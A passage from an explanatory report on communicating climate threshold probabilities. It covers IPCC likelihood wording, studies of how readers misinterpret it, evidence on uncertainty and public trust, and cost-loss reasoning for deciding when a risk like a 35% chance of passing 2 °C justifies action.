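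A designed ensemble explores known uncertainties much better, but it can't include a process that nobody has thought of. For the remaining uncertainty, Rougier and Crucifix recommend bringing experts together for several days with a trained facilitator to challenge the unstated assumptions behind one another's probabilities. They expect the ranges to widen as the experts discover what they had left out. They also warn that clients may prefer an expert who gives a narrow range, because it looks like greater expertise. A published record of scores would help expose false precision in forecasts for next year, but no such record exists for forecasts of 2100.

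## Wording the probability and how readers understand it

Many readers meet a threshold probability as a phrase such as "very likely", with or without the number behind it. In climate science, these phrases usually come from a scale that the IPCC sets for the authors of its reports:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
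| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, explain why probabilities are expressed in words rather than numbers. Some of the events are loosely defined, their uncertainty is hard to measure, and experts who disagree about the exact figure can accept the same phrase. The drawback is what the psychologists call an "illusion of communication", in which people assume everyone else understands a phrase as they do.

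The ranges also overlap, so a 91% chance is both "very likely" and "likely". A reader who sees only "likely" can't tell whether the probability is 70% or 95%. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report*, which follows the same scale, describes the boundaries between categories as "fuzzy". The IPCC's separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, rates the evidence and the agreement among experts, not the probability.

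### How readers translate the words

Budescu and colleagues asked 223 volunteers from a US university community to read 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report, a few of them reworded, and to estimate the probability that the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC scale with a click. For the remaining two groups, each phrase had a numerical range beside it in the sentence. These were the median estimates:

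| Phrase | IPCC range | Words only in the sentence | Words and numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | above 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 33% | 17% |

The median for "very likely" was only four points too low, but readers disagreed widely, and a quarter of them put the phrase below 70%. Among readers who never saw the IPCC scale, 75% gave a best estimate for this phrase outside the IPCC range, compared with 58% of those who could look the scale up and 53% of those who saw the numbers in the sentence. Many readers also put at least two phrases in the wrong order, for example by giving "likely" a higher probability than "very likely". Including numbers in the sentence reduced the share who did so from 64% to 50%.

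This scoring is strict, since an answer of 89% for "very likely" counts as a misreading. It also makes some shift towards 50% inevitable. Nobody can answer above 100%, so if readers understand "very likely" as about 95% but answer roughly, nearly all their misses will be too low. But rough answers can't explain a median of 33% for "very unlikely".

The volunteers were mostly young, and 60% were students. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later survey of 25 samples in 17 languages, with almost 11,000 valid responses. In every sample, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase increased the share of estimates that matched the IPCC's meaning from 19% to 37% for "very likely". FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reported that the share rose from 27%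 to 40% across the four phrases tested, which still left most estimates outside the intended range.

Numbers also led readers of different languages to interpret the phrases more similarly, which matters because translation adds its own errors. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations varied more and were much further from the IPCC's.

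Another remedy is to redefine the phrases to match how readers understand them. Budescu and others used the US responses to set a new range for each phrase, then tested those ranges on the British and Australian responses. About 40% of the estimates matched the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's. Part of the gain arises because the new ranges for "very likely" and "very unlikely" are wider, which makes them easier to match but also less informative.

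Two IPCC authors disagreed about whether to act on the study. Verma, Howgego and Padma, writing for the news site SciDev.Net, quoted Shreekant Gupta, who had led the chapter on risk and uncertainty in the latest report on cutting emissions, as saying that the IPCC should consider the study carefully. N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped to draft that report's summary, saw no reason for change, arguing that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the phrases and none had seriously objected. But the lack of objections is weak evidence that they understood, because people who misread a phrase without realizing it would not object. The IPCC's 2021 report still defined "very likely" as 90–100%, according to the table in R Street Institute's *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021).

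### One forecast, two phrases

In May 2026, the WMO announced that it was "very likely (91% chance)" that at least one year in 2026–2030 would exceed 1.5 °C. Two days later, the Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Predicted El Niño increases chance of 2027 being next record-breaking warm year* (2026) described the same result as "all but certain".

The IPCC phrase closest to "all but certain" is "virtually certain", which means a probability of at least 99%. The May forecast gave 91%, which did not support "all but certain" because it left a 9% chance that the event would not happen, compared with at most 1% for "virtually certain". By November, "all but certain" had become a fair description, because 2026 alone was almost sure to pass 1.5 °C.

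The Climate Centre printed the 91% next to its phrase, so a careful reader could correct for the wording. It is unclear whether most readers would. In the experiments by Budescu and colleagues, the numbers always agreed with the phrase, and people may respond differently when the two conflict.

Correct use of the scale can still mislead readers. The WMO called the 86% chance of a new record year "likely", and the Climate Centre used the same word for the 75% chance that the five-year mean exceeds 1.5 °C. One word therefore covers two probabilities 11 points apart, while 91%, only five points above 86%, is "very likely". The 91% is a share of 250 model runs, and it would have fallen below 90%, the lower limit of "very likely", if three or four fewer runs had exceeded the threshold.

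Budescu and colleagues recommend printing a range with every phrase and making it as narrow as the evidence allows, such as "likely (80–90%)". When the range beside "very likely" was five percentage points wide, the typical distance between a volunteer's lowest and highest plausible values fell from 23 to 11 points.

### What the percentage is a percentage of

Numerical probabilities can also be ambiguous. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York whether that forecast means rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow.

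When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that it will rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two thirds of the New Yorkers surveyed chose this meaning, but only a fifth to a third of the people in each European city did. The most common answer in the European cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time. That would make rain certain, whereas a 30% chance means that tomorrow will probably be dry. When explaining the forecast in their own words, some people said that three out of ten meteorologists expect rain, and others thought that the percentage described how much rain would fall.

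Familiarity does not seem to eliminate the confusion. People who had been exposed to such forecasts for more of their lives chose the right answer more often, but the correlation was only 0.2. Fleischhut, Herzog and Hertwig (2020), in *Weather Literacy in Times of Climate Change*, put the same question to a representative sample of 1,004 people in Germany in January 2017, and most still got it wrong. In the University of Washington's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Joslyn reports that many Americans also take a 20% chance of rain to mean that it will rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time.

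The wording of the correct answer may have put some people off. One respondent in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd", and many people, when asked to explain the forecast in their own words, repeated that there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain. They may have understood that it might stay dry without thinking of a set of similar days. The survey therefore probably overstates how many people would misuse the forecast.

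Gigerenzer and colleagues conclude that forecasters should state the reference class, the set of cases that the percentage refers to. For a threshold probability, that set usually consists of simulated futures. The WMO's 91% means that at least one of the five years is above 1.5 °C in 91% of the model runs. By analogy with rain forecasts, a reader could think that the world will be above 1.5 °C for 91% of the period, that 91% of the planet will be, or that 91% of scientists expect it. The rain surveys don't measure how common these misreadings are for temperature forecasts. Readers may misunderstand temperature forecasts more often, since they have seen many days like tomorrow but there will be only one 2026–2030. A young woman in Athens came close to what forecasters mean by a 30% chance of rain when she said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them.

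A percentage can also become attached to the wrong event. The POST briefing for the UK Parliament gives 91% as both the chance of a year above 1.5 °C and the chance that the 2026 El Niño reaches a record peak. The Climate Centre changed the event slightly by writing "before 2030", which leaves out the last of the five years. Dropping a year can lower the probability but not raise it.

### "Temporarily exceed 1.5 °C"

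The most serious misreading is to confuse one year above 1.5 °C with a breach of the Paris Agreement. A reader who knows 1.5 °C only as the Paris limit could easily mistake a 91% chance of exceeding it for a 91% chance that the agreement fails by 2030.

The usual measure for the Paris limit is a 20-year average. In Vera-Valdés and Kvist's simulations, that average has only an even chance of being above 1.5 °C in June 2030. POST says that even a sustained rise above 1.5 °C would not mean that efforts to cut emissions had failed, because risks grow with every increment of warming and later cuts would still affect how far temperatures exceed the limit and for how long.

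The WMO writes that the temperature will "temporarily exceed" 1.5 °C, to try to keep readers from mistaking a single year for long-term warming. But "temporarily" also suggests that temperatures will fall back afterwards, which is not part of the 91% forecast. In most of the possible futures with a year above 1.5 °C, the five-year average is above it as well.

A longer wording avoids both problems: "a 91% chance that at least one calendar year from 2026 to 2030 will be more than 1.5 °C warmer than the 1850–1900 average". Writers can then explain in a second sentence that the Paris limit refers to a 20-year average. The Climate Centre included this explanation, but two paragraphs after the 91% figure.

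An experiment by Budescu and colleagues suggests that how precisely a sentence describes an event may affect how people read the probability attached to it. Volunteers assigned a higher probability to "likely" in a sentence about the most extreme hot nights, cold nights and cold days than in one that gave a figure in metres for sea level 125,000 years ago. The sentences also differed in other ways, including how threatening they sounded, so the vagueness of the first event may not explain the difference.

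### The same result in different formats

Vera-Valdés and Kvist's result for long-term warming in HadCRUT5 can take several forms. All of the following describe the same 1,000 simulated paths:

| Format | Example for 1.5 °C | Evidence on readers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability at a date | 99% in November 2040 | Tests of numbers beside words, but not of dates |
| Date of an even chance | June 2030 | In use, not tested by its users |
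| Range of dates | October 2024 to November 2040 | Tested, but the first result did not hold up |
| Curve over time | A line rising from 1% through 50% to 99% | Only indirect evidence, from a medical graph |
| Frequency | Above 1.5 °C in 990 of 1,000 simulated futures in November 2040 | Recommended, with one anecdote |
| Chance of staying below | 1% in November 2040 | Related wordings tested |

The date when the probability reaches 50% is the shortest format and looks most like a point forecast. "June 2030" doesn't show that the probability will take another ten years to reach 99%, and readers are unlikely to infer that uncertainty. In the German survey by Fleischhut and colleagues, people strongly underestimated how often a summer thunderstorm forecast is wrong when it states no probability.

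A range of dates for crossing a threshold shows the uncertainty, but forecasters have no good reason to expect it to cause more concern than a range of temperatures at a fixed date. Ballard and Lewandowsky (2015), in *When, not if*, compared the two formats. One version might describe warming of 1.6 to 2.4 °C by 2065, and the other warming of at least 2 °C arriving between 2054 and 2083. People who read the dates found the threat more serious and were more inclined to support action, but *Does "When" Really Feel More Certain than "If"?* (2019) reported two failed attempts to repeat the result. Dates also imply that the crossing is certain, which is misleading for 2 °C because large enough emission cuts could prevent it.

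A probability curve shows the chance of an early crossing, the date by which a crossing is as likely as not, and the chance of a late crossing, but it is harder to read. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a 2019 review, describes small focus groups in which women looked at a line graph of the benefits of breast cancer screening. Adding a confidence interval confused the less-educated groups and reduced their trust, while the more-educated groups were more accepting. The comparison is loose because a probability curve has no such interval around it, but it would still be sensible to print one or two dates in words beside the curve.

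Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who used to warn patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took the antidepressant Prozac. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He began to say instead that three to five out of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious. This is one doctor's experience, not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that it helped to say the numbers referred to patients, rather than to change percentages to whole numbers. "A 9 in 10 chance of exceeding 1.5 °C" is as ambiguous as 91%, whereas "in 9 out of 10 simulated futures, at least one year exceeds 1.5 °C" says what is being counted.

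Restating a probability as the chance of the opposite outcome can change the impression it makes. The IPCC judged it "extremely likely", or 95%, that people had caused most of the recent warming. *Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (Hannart and Naveau, 2017) restated this as a chance of roughly 1 in 20 that natural factors were the main cause, which is numerically equivalent but draws attention to the doubt.

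Readers in Budescu and colleagues' study did not treat "very likely" and "very unlikely" as exact opposites, though the study was not designed to test this. One sentence described it as very likely that heatwaves and heavy rain will continue to become more frequent, and another as very unlikely that they will not. Readers' median estimate was 86% across the sentences with "very likely", so it should have been 14% for "very unlikely". It was 33%, which leaves only 67% for the event itself. With numbers beside the words, the medians were 90% and 17%, and the mismatch shrank from 19 points to 7. Double negatives in some of the sentences probably caused part of the confusion.

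The word "unlikely" may mislead even without a double negative. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, people looked at a graph of projected sea-level rise and picked an outcome that was "unlikely". Most chose values outside the projected range, above 1 m or below 0.1 m. They did not tend to do so when the phrase was "a small probability". On this evidence, calling it "very unlikely" that every year to 2030 will stay at or below 1.5 °C may lead people to think the models rule it out, while "a 9% chance" makes clear that it is possible.

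When a probability is reversed, the new wording also has to describe the opposite of the original event. The opposite of "at least one year exceeds 1.5 °C" is "no year does", which has a 9% chance. "The five-year average stays at or below 1.5 °C" is a different event, with a 25% chance. If either is shortened to "the chance of staying below 1.5 °C", readers can't tell which is meant.

### Whether admitting uncertainty lowers trust

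Some scientists worry that people will trust them less if they state how uncertain they are. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a figure, such as UK unemployment or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and some with a statement that it was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower".

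Across the experiments, the range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and the vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range barely changed trust in the people behind the number (0.03), while the vague statement lowered it by 0.21. The researchers also ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Those who saw 3.9% with a range of 3.7 to 4.1% thought the figure was less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians as much as the other readers did.

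The way uncertainty was presented had some effect on trust. In one experiment, a range alone significantly reduced trust, but a central figure followed by the same range did not. Adding "plus or minus" after the figure also reduced trust, although a later experiment did not repeat that result. Adding only the word "estimated" had no effect on trust, apparently because people did not notice any uncertainty. Doubling the width of the range around an unemployment figure did not make the figure seem less certain, presumably because few people know how wide such a range normally is.

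Those figures all concerned the past or present, where people might expect experts to know the answer. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, extended the work to forecasts. In a survey of 10,519 people in 12 countries, they confirmed the earlier pattern for COVID-19 hospital admissions. They also showed 2,309 people in the UK either the current number of daily deaths or a forecast for the coming week. A numerical range did not significantly reduce trust in either, while a vague statement of uncertainty reduced trust in the number for both. The forecast had a much wider range than the current figure, so the study can't separate the effect of a wider range from the effect of predicting the future. Most threshold forecasts also cover much longer periods than a week.

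In one experiment, people were more likely to have high trust in scientists when a sea level prediction included its best and worst cases. Stanford News' *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes the experiment, which Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and colleagues ran with a representative sample of 1,174 Americans. Some read that the sea would rise by about 4 feet in 100 years. Others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7, and the share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points larger in this group. Giving only the worst case did not have the same benefit, according to the abstract of *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists' predictions* (2019).

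Half of the respondents read a further statement that storm surges could worsen the effects in unpredictable ways. The statement eliminated the gain and left high trust 4.9 points below the level for the single estimate. Howe and colleagues conclude that uncertainty helps when it has clear limits and harms when it doesn't. But the extra statement also described stronger storms that would carry seawater further inland, as Howe explains in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, so people may have reacted to the added threat. The effect sizes are also uncertain. If equal numbers of people read each of the six message combinations, each group had about 196, and a simple difference between two groups would have a standard error of up to five points.

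In these experiments, vague admissions of uncertainty fairly consistently did more damage than numerical ranges. The results differ on whether a range can increase trust. Howe and colleagues found that it did, while Kerr and colleagues never saw an increase and mention another COVID-19 study in which a range around predicted deaths reduced trust in scientists. Perhaps people expect less precision about sea level in 100 years than about deaths next week. Averages also hide opposite reactions. According to the 2019 review, ranges made a source seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people across several studies, and dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%.

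Recent reviews in health research have not resolved the disagreement. *Public perceptions of biospecimen sampling and uncertainty*, on personalised nutrition, cites experiments in which stating uncertainty reduced credibility and others in which it increased trust. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* points to a benefit that a single survey can't detect. In a vaccine experiment by Batteux and colleagues, people learned that a vaccine worked less well than a government representative had told them. They lost less trust if the first message had admitted uncertainty.

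In June 2026, Berkeley Earth warned that the 12% chance of a record year might be too low. On its own, this was the kind of vague warning that lowers trust in a number. But Berkeley Earth also quoted a 25% chance from other approaches, which gave readers an idea of how large the error might be.

None of these trust experiments tested a range around a probability, which is harder to explain than a range around a temperature. If the WMO added the uncertainty in its baseline to the 75% chance for the five-year mean, the result would be roughly "75% (25–94%)", which readers might take to mean that the forecasters had no idea. Writing "75% with the standard estimate of past warming, about 25% with the lowest and about 94% with the highest" would at least show readers where the range comes from.

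## What policymakers gain and lose

Vera-Valdés and Kvist want climate scientists to give the odds that the world will pass 1.5 °C instead of naming the year when it will. Two of their reasons concern policy. If the world hasn't passed 1.5 °C by the named year, people who deny climate change can use the failed prediction to dismiss the science, as they have done with cold winters. Odds that rise over time also show governments the consequences of delay.

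In the HadCRUT5 simulations, the probability that the threshold has been crossed reaches 50% in June 2030. It rises by only about one percentage point a month around then, so the crossing has roughly a 12% chance of falling in 2030. Even with a perfect model, a forecaster who named that year would probably be wrong.

A probability is safer than a date partly because one outcome can't refute it, but that also makes it harder for the public to hold forecasters to account. A missed date might do less damage than Vera-Valdés and Kvist fear, because the 20-year average centred on June 2030 will not be complete until 2040.

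The second reason needs a different calculation, because their curve rises as the simulated world warms and would rise over the next few years under almost any climate policy. The effect of delay is the difference between the probability of an event if governments act now and its probability if they wait. For example, under the carbon budgets of Forster and colleagues, a plan that emits 690 billion tonnes of CO₂ in total from the start of 2026 gives an 83% chance of staying below 2 °C. If governments first keep emissions at 42 billion tonnes a year for four years and then carry out the same plan, the total rises to 858 billion tonnes and the chance falls to about 67%.

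Each year of delay raises the probability of crossing the threshold by about four percentage points. It also raises the central estimate of warming by about 0.02 °C, which sounds much less serious although it describes the effect of the same delay. Vera-Valdés and Kvist could not make this comparison because their model doesn't include emissions.

### When a 35% risk justifies acting

A better argument for probabilities is that people with different costs should act at different levels of risk. Suppose a city can pay C for protection that prevents a loss of L if warming passes 2 °C, and the chance of that is p. Protection costs C whatever happens. Without it, the city loses L with probability p, so its expected loss is pL. Protection is cheaper on average when

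C < pL, or p > C/L.

Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits this cost–loss rule to work that Thompson and Brier published in 1955.

Suppose a city can spend 20 million euros on protection that would prevent a loss of 100 million if the temperature passes 2 °C. It should act if the chance of that is above 20%. The central forecast is 1.9 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.26 °C. Assuming a normal distribution, the chance of passing 2 °C is 35% and the expected loss is 35 million, so protection saves 15 million on average. An official who saw only "1.9 °C" would probably conclude that the temperature will stay below 2 °C and the city can wait. A second city, where the same protection costs 50 million, should wait, because that is more than the expected loss.

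A yes-or-no forecast can't serve both cities. Carter points out that forecasters who predict the more likely outcome in effect assume that C/L is 0.5 for everyone.

A single temperature can still lead to the right decision if it is the right quantile, meaning the value that the outcome has a stated chance of staying below. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) explains that a user whose cost–loss ratio is 0.1 should act when the 90% quantile passes the threshold. The first city has a ratio of 0.2, so it needs the 80% quantile, which is 2.12 °C in its forecast, and it should build. Users with different ratios need different quantiles, but they can all use the same probability.

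The rule also depends on good calibration. Take the 20 invented forecasts used earlier to explain the Brier score: three events followed ten forecasts of 20%, and six followed ten forecasts of 80%. Give the forecasts to two users who each lose 100 if an event catches them unprotected:

| Cost of protection | Expense using the forecasts | Cheapest expense without forecasts | Expense with perfect forecasts |
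|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 800 | 900 (never protect) | 450 |
| 25 | 550 | 500 (always protect) | 225 |

Both users protect only when the forecast is 80%. The first saves 100, but the second loses 50 compared with protecting every time. That user should protect whenever the probability is above 25%, and the event happened 30% of the time when the forecast was 20%.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, uses relative economic value for this reason. This measure is the saving from a forecast as a share of the saving from a perfect forecast. Here it is 22% for the first user and −18% for the second. The Brier score gives one figure for all users, so it does not show this difference.

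### Salting roads and planting crops

People may not use probabilities as the rule requires. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (Joslyn and LeClerc, 2012) studies this with a game about icy roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the experiments in full.

Students played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing, so salting paid off when the chance of freezing was at least 17%. Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, such as 35 °F. One group saw only that, and the others also saw either the chance of freezing as a percentage, the same chance as a number of days in 100, or a computer's recommendation based on the 17% rule. The typical forecast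 error was twice as large in one half of the game as in the other.

These are the results for the 150 students who saw the more accurate forecasts first:

| Forecast shown | Average loss per night compared with the best choices | Trust (1 to 5) | Failure to salt at a 17–23% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $330 | 2.14 | 51% |
| Temperature and recommendation | $293 | 2.21 | 51% |
| Temperature and percentage | $223 | 2.58 | 65% |
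| Temperature and days in 100 | $205 | 2.82 | 54% |

Adding the chance of freezing helped students tell dangerous nights from safe ones and reduced the avoidable loss by about a third. It helped most when the forecasts were less accurate. But students often left the roads unsalted when the risk was just high enough to justify salting (last column), and those who saw a percentage did so most often. Students in that group who described a cut-off put it at 31% on average, almost twice the correct value. Of the 155 students in the whole experiment who saw a chance of freezing, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty, which is how to work out the correct cut-off.

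The experiment is also relevant to the fear that a missed forecast discredits the forecaster. Larger errors lowered trust in every group. Students who saw probabilities trusted the forecasts more throughout, but their trust did not fall significantly less. Among the other 134 students, who saw the less accurate forecasts first, probabilities had no significant effect on trust or decisions. If climate forecasts work the same way, adding probabilities after a prominent failure may be too late to improve either.

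Explaining the recommendation did not help either. In a second experiment, some students learned how the computer arrived at the 17% rule, and others learned why following it would earn more in the long run. Neither group earned more or trusted the advice more than students who got only the advice.

In a third experiment, showing students both the recommendation and the chance of freezing improved their decisions compared with showing temperature alone, mainly because they salted less often when it wasn't worthwhile. Students who saw both still failed to salt on 51 to 60% of the nights with a 17–23% risk, compared with 55% for temperature alone, so the results don't really show that the combination also reduces risk-taking at low probabilities, as LeClerc concludes.

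In a game closer to climate policy, students advised farmers to plant either a crop that earned $100 an acre in any weather or one that earned $200 in a normal year and lost $100 in a drought. If p is the probability of drought, the riskier crop is the better choice when 200 − 300p > 100, or when p is below one third. Some students saw the risk as a percentage. Others saw only "drought" if the risk was above one third or "no drought" if it was below, so they could have made the best choice every time by following the projection.

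The students who saw percentages still did better. Their choices were worth an average of $123 an acre out of a possible $126, compared with $118 for the others. When the risk was low, they chose the safe crop only 7% of the time, compared with 19% in the other group. Learning the result after each choice made no difference, which is encouraging for climate decisions, where results may take decades.

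Both games were simpler than real decisions. The researchers made the probabilities reliable and told the players every cost. The players could repeat the decision dozens of times, and they could not influence the weather.

### Decisions unlike salting a road

Salt prevents accidents but doesn't change the chance of frost. Cutting emissions lowers the chance of passing a temperature limit, usually without removing it. If action reduces the probability from p₀ to p₁, it is worthwhile on average when

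(p₀ − p₁)L > C.

With C = 20 and L = 100, a 35% risk justifies action under the simple rule. But if the action only lowers the risk to 20%, it costs 20 to prevent an expected loss of 15. It would have to bring the risk below 15% to pay for itself. This is another reason a government needs a separate probability for each policy. The simple rule still works for a city that can only adapt.

The benefits of emission cuts also go mostly to other countries. Suppose ten equal countries could together remove the 35% risk at a total cost of 20, for a net gain of 15. A country acting alone would pay 2 and lower the risk by 3.5 percentage points, which would reduce the world's expected loss by 3.5 but its own by only 0.35. Under the cost–loss rule, each country should therefore not act, even though all would be better off if they all did. An agreement between the countries could solve this problem,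 but a more accurate probability can't.

Even within a country, a warning only helps if people act on it. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add a compliance rate q, the chance that someone takes protective action after a warning. The expected cost of issuing a warning is then

qC + (1 − q)pL.

With q = 60% and the same figures, this is 26, compared with 35 without a warning and 20 if everyone complies. If q is constant, the risk that justifies a warning remains C/L, because low compliance reduces the benefit without reversing it. But q may fall as false alarms accumulate, and anyone who warns at a 20% risk should expect four out of five warnings to be false alarms. In the salting game, LeClerc found that false alarms reduced trust and led to worse decisions, but adding a probability had a larger effect than reducing the number of false alarms.

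The rule also minimises average expense over many decisions, but the world will pass 2 °C for the first time only once. Carter notes that businesses with little capital should protect themselves more often than the rule requires, because a run of losses could ruin them. Similar reasoning applies to irreversible harm, because later savings cannot make up for it. Climate Analytics' *Latest science on the 1.5°C limit of the Paris Agreement* (2025) lists permanent ice loss, species extinction and ecosystem collapse among the risks that grow beyond 1.5 °C.

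The possibility of much greater damage can be partly included in L, the expected loss if the threshold is crossed. If that loss is 100 with a probability of 90% and 1,000 with a probability of 10%, L is 190. Action at a cost C of 20 is then justified when the risk of crossing the threshold is above about 11%, instead of the 20% that would apply if the loss were always 100. If nobody can estimate the worst-case loss, C/L has no definite value and choosing an acceptable risk is a political decision.

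A probability may also encourage people to wait. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which students considered booking a holiday. Those who didn't yet know whether they had passed an exam were much less likely to book, and would pay a small sum to postpone the decision. Waiting made some sense for them because they would soon know their results. A government that responds to a 35% risk by waiting for better science may learn little for years while emissions continue. The review found no systematic research on how this kind of uncertainty affects decisions, so it is unclear how often governments delay decisions for this reason.

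### What a threshold leaves out

Under the cost–loss rule, the loss is the same however far the temperature rises past the limit. Four hypothetical emissions plans illustrate the differences in damage that this ignores. The last column shows damage, assuming it grows with the square of warming.

| Plan | Possible warming | Chance above 2 °C | Median | 90% quantile | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
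| A | 1.9 °C (70%) or 2.1 °C (30%) | 30% | 1.9 °C | 2.1 °C | 3.85 |
| B | 1.7 °C (70%) or 2.7 °C (30%) | 30% | 1.7 °C | 2.7 °C | 4.21 |
| C | 1.98 °C (certain) | 0% | 1.98 °C | 1.98 °C | 3.92 |
| D | 2.02 °C (certain) | 100% | 2.02 °C | 2.02 °C | 4.08 |

Plans A and B have the same chance of passing 2 °C, although B could pass it by seven times as much. Plans C and D have probabilities at opposite ends of the scale, but their warming differs by only 0.04 °C and their damage by about 4%. Similarly, 1.49 and 1.51 °C are on different sides of the 1.5 °C Paris limit but differ by less than the uncertainty in measuring long-term warming.

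Each measure ranks the plans differently. B has the lowest median and the highest expected damage. If damage instead grew in proportion to warming, D would be the worst plan and B the second worst. Expected damage is the most useful measure for choosing between plans, but it requires a damage curve that nobody knows well. A threshold probability doesn't need that curve, but it ignores how damage varies on each side of the limit. It would rank plans correctly if all the damage came in one jump at 2 °C.

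According to Climate Analytics, every increment of warming increases the probability and intensity of hazards, and passing 1.5 °C raises the likelihood of crossing tipping points. It calls for limits on the likelihood, magnitude and duration of any overshoot (the period above 1.5 °C before temperatures come back down), but a threshold probability covers only the likelihood.

Once the probability is close to 100%, it also no longer helps policymakers compare policies. The world is almost certain to pass 1.5 °C both under current policies and in the lowest scenario UNEP considers achievable, although UNEP's 66% warming levels for the two differ by about 1 °C. Forecasters can switch to the chance of passing 2 °C, or of returning to 1.5 °C by 2100, but readers then have to follow the odds of a different event.

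A high quantile of projected warming shows a benefit of emission cuts that the median understates. In *Analysis of climate policy targets under uncertainty*, Webster, Sokolov and colleagues (2012) ran a set of emissions paths many times through a climate and economic model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and found that emission limits reduced extreme warming more than median warming. Cuts prevent more warming if the climate responds more strongly to CO₂. Avoiding 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ lowers warming by 0.45 °C in the central case, but by about 0.64 °C if the response is as strong as carbon budgets with an 83% chance of staying below the threshold allow for.

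Webster and colleagues warn that comparing the medians of several models can greatly understate the uncertainty within each one. For example, the simple climate models MAGICC and FaIR agree closely, but the spread within each model is far larger than the gap between them.

Rougier and Crucifix would give policymakers the full distribution. They propose a grid of possible interventions against scenarios for technology, the economy and population, where each cell contains a histogram of warming or, better still, of losses. A reader could use the grid to work out any quantile, the expected damage, or the chance of passing any threshold.

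Apart from the amount of information, the drawback is that wide histograms can make policies look alike, as Rougier and Crucifix recognise. A partial remedy is to compare the policies under the same assumptions about the climate. Two plans that differ by 1,000 billion tonnes of CO₂ may have heavily overlapping temperature ranges, but however the climate responds, the plan with lower emissions ends up cooler, probably by 0.27 to 0.63 °C.

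### "Well below 2 °C" as a probability

Governments also use probabilities to define their goals. The Paris Agreement's limit of "well below 2 °C" has no official definition, and Lamboll and Rogelj trace how it came to be interpreted as a probability. Analysts generally took the earlier Cancún Agreements' limit of "below 2 °C" to mean at least a 66% chance of staying below that level, which the IPCC calls "likely". UNEP used "likely below 2 °C" in its 2015 *Emissions Gap Report*, and the International Energy Agency (IEA) later read the Paris limit the same way.

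Lamboll and Rogelj note that statistics based on this reading have since appeared in two Dutch court cases, one brought by the environmental group Urgenda against the state and one by Milieudefensie against the oil company Shell, and in a European Parliament resolution of November 2023. They argue that the probability should be clearly higher than 66% because "well below" is stricter than "below". Some researchers use 83% or 90%.

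Each probability corresponds to a median peak temperature, which Lamboll and Rogelj calculate from hundreds of emissions scenarios. With the knowledge available when governments adopted the agreement, MAGICC gives:

| Chance of staying below 2 °C | Median peak warming | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 1.83 °C | "Likely" on the IPCC scale |
| 83% | 1.63 °C | About one standard deviation above the median in IPCC carbon budgets |
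| 90% | 1.54 °C | "Very likely" on the IPCC scale |

Requiring a 90% chance of staying below 2 °C, rather than a 66% chance, lowers median warming by about 0.3 °C. The 90% goal is almost the same as a median of 1.5 °C, and Lamboll and Rogelj suspect that not everyone realised this when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

Their main objection is that a fixed probability permits more warming as uncertainty narrows. On a normal curve, the highest permitted median is

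m = 2 − zσ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the forecast and z depends on the chosen probability (1.28 for 90%). With σ at its present value of about 0.35 °C, the median can be no higher than 1.55 °C. If σ falls to 0.20 °C, the permitted median is 1.74 °C, and at 0.10 °C it is 1.87 °C. The goal drifts towards 2 °C although its wording stays the same. The only exception is a 50% chance, where z is zero and the median equals the limit however uncertain the forecast is.

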